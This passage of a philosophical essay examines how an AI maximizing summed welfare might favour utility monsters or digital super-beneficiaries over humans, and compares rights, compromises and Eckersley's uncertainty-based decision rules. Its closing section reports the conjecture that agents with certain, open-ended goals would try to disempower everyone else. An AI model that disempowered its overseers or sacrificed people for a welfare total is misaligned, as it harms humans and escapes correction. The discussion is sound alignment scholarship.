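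According to the encyclopedia entry, this argument is too quick. Without believing in a giant social person, a utilitarian can start from the idea that it is rational to reduce harm whoever suffers it, and treat the dentist example as the special case where only one person is involved. Nozick also needs a further step, because even if the monster's gain can't compensate you for your loss, it doesn't follow that imposing the loss wrongs you. The entry says Nozick offers suggestive material for that step but no compelling case.

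Chappell and Meissner reply that everyone in need also has only one life, and that would include the monster. People can't reasonably demand a veto over every policy that leaves them worse off, and anyone who supports taxing high incomes to help others already accepts some uncompensated losses. This defeats the idea that no one may ever be made worse off for someone else's benefit, but paying a tax is a much smaller loss than dying.

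They also mention that people who didn't know who they would be might agree to maximize the sum, because it gives each of them the highest expected welfare. In the square-root example with 100 ordinary people and one efficient being, maximizing the sum would raise a person's expected welfare from about 6 under equal shares to about 31. But a cautious person could reasonably refuse, because they would have a 100 in 101 chance of being ordinary and getting a tenth of the welfare that equal shares would have given them.

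It would be a mistake to replace the sum with a rule that compares claims one at a time, by how much each person stands to gain or lose, and satisfies the strongest. That rule is appealing because of cases like T. M. Scanlon's, in which a television station would have to interrupt a football broadcast to spare an injured worker an hour of severe pain. Helping the worker seems right however many people are watching. But if a monster would gain 200 units of welfare from a sacrifice in which eight billion people each lost 100, the rule would require the sacrifice, because the monster has the strongest claim. Maximizing the sum would forbid it. Rights also avoid this result, because they don't depend on the size of the monster's claim.

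Nozick left open whether rights give way to avoid what he called "catastrophic moral horror". Just before introducing the utility monster, he also suggested that a constraint might be relaxed to prevent excruciating suffering, as when slight discomfort for one person would save 10,000 animals from agony. He could therefore agree with Chappell about the second without electricity and still reject the deaths. An AI's designers would have to specify where such exceptions begin, and a monster in deep enough agony would qualify under any exception based on the total amount of suffering.

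### What a constrained AI could still give away

Negative rights like Nozick's forbid killing people or taking what they own, but they don't entitle anyone to a share of unowned resources. Suppose 100 people own 10 units each, and the AI has a new stock of unowned resources to distribute. If each person's utility is the square root of their resources, a monster that gets 100 times as much utility from the same resources gains more than anyone else from each new unit until it holds 100,000. An AI that maximizes summed utility while respecting these rights would therefore give the monster the first 100,000 units and the people nothing.

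Shulman and Bostrom argue that under moral theories other than utilitarianism, super-beneficiaries could also have stronger claims than humans to unowned resources and to aid from the state. Unowned resources could include minerals on asteroids or the energy of other stars. Super-beneficiaries could leave humans with less without violating anybody's rights.

A basic income shows how this could happen under ordinary principles. Fast copying would make equal payments too small for humans to live on. Replacing them with equal benefits wouldn't help, because the state would then spend most of the money on minds that are cheap to run. The same sum might buy a year of life for a digital mind or a day for a human. Equal voting rights would make this harder to resist. A digital majority could control both the payments and the property rules, so a constrained AI might protect property that the majority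 had reassigned to itself.

Humans could claim a privilege for themselves, much as states do more for their own citizens than for needier foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar reasoning to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals. A privilege based on social ties might also favor some AIs over some humans, since an AI that works as someone's assistant or adviser could be closer to that person than a human stranger on the other side of the world.

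Digital minds might also have rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* point out that most animals lead separate lives too, and ask whether they have rights for that reason. One could ask the same about software minds. If they do have rights, the AI couldn't delete a super-beneficiary to save humans, just as it couldn't kill humans to feed the super-beneficiary.

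### Leaving humanity 0.01%

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. They compare this with giving everything to one group or the other. Hong's theory can produce the same split by giving priority to groups, but Shulman and Bostrom argue that both sides can accept it. For someone who cares about total welfare, it is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think it may also be more than 90% as good for humans as having everything, because digital minds would make the world so rich that even 0.01% would be an enormous fortune.

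How good it is for humans depends on how fast their returns diminish. Suppose total resources grow to a million times what humanity has today. A share of 0.01% would leave humans with 100 times their present resources. Compared with keeping everything, they would get the following fraction of the possible gain:

| Human utility from $x$ times present resources | Fraction of the gain humans would get |
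|---|---|
| $\sqrt{x}$ | 0.9% |
| $\ln x$ | 33% |
| $-1/x$ | 99% |

With logarithmic utility, humans would get 90% of the gain only if resources grew by a factor of $10^{40}$. The estimate is more plausible if extra wealth soon stops improving people's lives, which may happen once individuals have a hundred times as much as they do today.

The compromise is attractive when neither side knows who will prevail. If humans value the compromise 90% as much as total victory, and place no value on defeat, they should accept it unless their chance of winning outright is above 90%. Someone who cares only about total welfare should accept it unless super-beneficiaries are at least 99.99% likely to get everything. The compromise also hedges against moral error. But an AI that maximizes summed utility, and is certain that super-beneficiaries benefit more from every unit, would never choose it voluntarily,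 because giving them the last 0.01% always raises the total.

The agreement would be harder to keep than to make, because digital minds would probably outnumber and outthink humans after the division. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement and who would design their successors to want the same. They compare this to how societies protect minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family.

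However, it may be wrong to build minds to consent to their creators' privileges. Many people would object if parents genetically engineered children to defer to them. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between that case and digital minds. Programmers have no natural default, since they have to give a digital mind some set of preferences. And an engineered child might feel torn between the implanted wish and other desires, while a digital mind might be free of such conflicts. The absence of conflict removes a source of suffering, along with one of the ways a mind might discover that someone had treated it unfairly.

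### Not creating the monster

It might be easier never to create beings with such strong claims. *Why is it possible to enhance moral status* (Agar 2012) argues for this in the case of "post-persons", whose moral status would be higher than ours. Many philosophers think everyone above a certain threshold of reasoning ability has the same status. Agar compares the threshold to a language school's placement test. Small differences in ability don't move a student out of the intermediate class, but a large enough one does. Similarly, reasoning far beyond the human range might bring a higher status.

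Such beings could be a problem even for an AI that respects rights. Agar cites Jeff McMahan's suggestion that rights come in degrees of strength. Even if it is permissible to sacrifice one innocent human to save some very large number of others, it might be wrong to sacrifice a post-person to save the same number. Agar calls post-persons "especially morally needy beings" whose needs should take precedence over ours. But he says we have no duty to create them, and "we avoid creating their needs by avoiding creating them". Shulman and Bostrom note that the same reasoning applies to super-beneficiaries, who would have a dominant claim to scarce resources once they existed.

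Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, questions Agar's prediction that post-persons would leave us worse off. Agar bases it on cases like that of rhesus monkeys, which are probably worse off because humans exist. But humans often mistreat monkeys, whereas Agar assumes post-persons would treat us only in ways that morality permits. Morality might require them to compensate us for any harm.

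Douglas adds that the harm might be worth it. Suppose an observer with godlike powers could add humans to a world that contained only other animals. The animals would suffer, but many of the humans would lead rich lives, and it isn't clear that the observer should leave them out. Upgrading existing people would also benefit those people, provided they remained the same individuals. The analogy is uncomfortable because we may be glad that humans exist despite the harm to other animals, and accepting it would mean accepting similar harm to ourselves.

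Douglas's argument assumes that we have some reason to create good lives, which person-affecting views deny. Their slogan comes from the philosopher Jan Narveson, who held that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". On a strict version, we have no duty to create super-beneficiaries, and a duty not to create them if they would harm existing people.

Shulman and Bostrom point out that this protection doesn't extend to future generations. Suppose a government starts a project that will produce super-beneficiaries in 150 years. The project changes where people work and whom they meet, so within a few generations it changes who is born. The people who eventually lose their resources would never have existed without it, and if their lives are still worth living, the strict view implies that the project hasn't made them worse off. The same argument implies that we have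 no reason to limit climate change for the sake of people not yet born, and might have a reason not to try if it required sacrifices from us, which few people accept. A weaker view gives existing people extra weight without ignoring everyone else, but enormous gains for new beings could then outweigh our losses.

The case against creating a being in agony is much stronger. Many philosophers who see no duty to create happy lives think we have a strong reason not to create miserable ones, even when that requires considerable sacrifice from us. This would rule out making Chappell's monster but give us no reason to avoid making Nozick's.

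None of these arguments justifies destroying a monster that already exists. In the discussion of Goetz's post, one commenter imagines an innocent being that suffers unimaginably unless someone gives it five dollars. Another asks why someone who would prefer it not to exist shouldn't kill it. A third answers that killing someone who is alive and asking to live is very different from never creating them. If the third commenter is right, a policy of not creating super-beneficiaries has to succeed everywhere, because a single company or state that broke it could leave everyone else facing the monster's claims.

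### An AI that isn't certain of its goal

All these proposals have the AI maximize a single fixed function, which Eckersley would give up in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*. He starts from theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about comparing populations. Each theorem lists principles that seem hard to deny, such as that one population is better than another of the same size if it is perfectly equal and everyone in it is happier than everyone in the other. It then describes a series of worlds. The principles rank each world at least as high as the one before, but they also rank the first above the last, so no consistent ranking can satisfy them all. Because people disagree so much about which principle to reject, Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build one answer into an AI that makes high-stakes decisions.

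The AI could instead leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. Eckersley proves that it must then be unsure about at least two of the steps in such a cycle. If it were certain about every step but one, those steps would determine the remaining one.

The AI could instead assign probabilities to different rankings. Suppose a cycle has six steps. Any consistent ranking must violate at least one step, so the probabilities of violating each step must add up to at least 1, and at least one of those probabilities must be 1/6 or more. In a cycle with $n+1$ steps, at least one must be $1/(n+1)$ or more. Further argument cannot make the AI confident that it is violating none of the principles.

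Eckersley's AI could know everyone's preferences perfectly and still be unsure how to combine them, whereas Russell's machine is uncertain only about what people want.

Eckersley doesn't discuss utility monsters, but one of his decision rules would often stop the AI from feeding one. Under this rule, the AI takes the action most likely to be best only if that action's probability exceeds the next highest by a required margin. Otherwise it asks for supervision. If the AI assigns a 60% probability to feeding the monster being right and 40% to refusing, and the required margin is 30 percentage points, it asks. The rule depends on how likely each option is to be better, not on how much better it would be. If the AI multiplied the probabilities by the stakes, a 1% chance that the plain sum was correct could be enough to make it feed the monster, because the monster's gains under the plain sum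 might be trillions of times larger than any other gain or loss.

Some of the other rules offer less protection. Eckersley also considers choosing at random among the actions that are sufficiently likely to be best, giving each a probability that matches its likelihood of being best. If the AI then had a 30% chance each year of feeding everyone to the monster, it would have about a 97% chance of doing so within ten years. Doing nothing would leave Chappell's monster in agony. Asking for supervision would pass the decision to people the monster might eat.

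Uncertainty also helps only if the AI takes seriously some view that opposes the sacrifice. Total and average utilitarianism can both recommend feeding the monster, and an AI unsure only about which of the two is correct would then have no doubt that it should do so.

Eckersley ends by conjecturing that powerful agents whose goals are open-ended and certain will almost always try to disempower everyone else, and that agents with uncertain goals won't, unless the others threaten a wide range of possible goals. If he is right, people could still object to what an AI with uncertain goals was doing and perhaps stop it. But an AI can leave people in control of their own affairs and still give every unclaimed asteroid to the monster.
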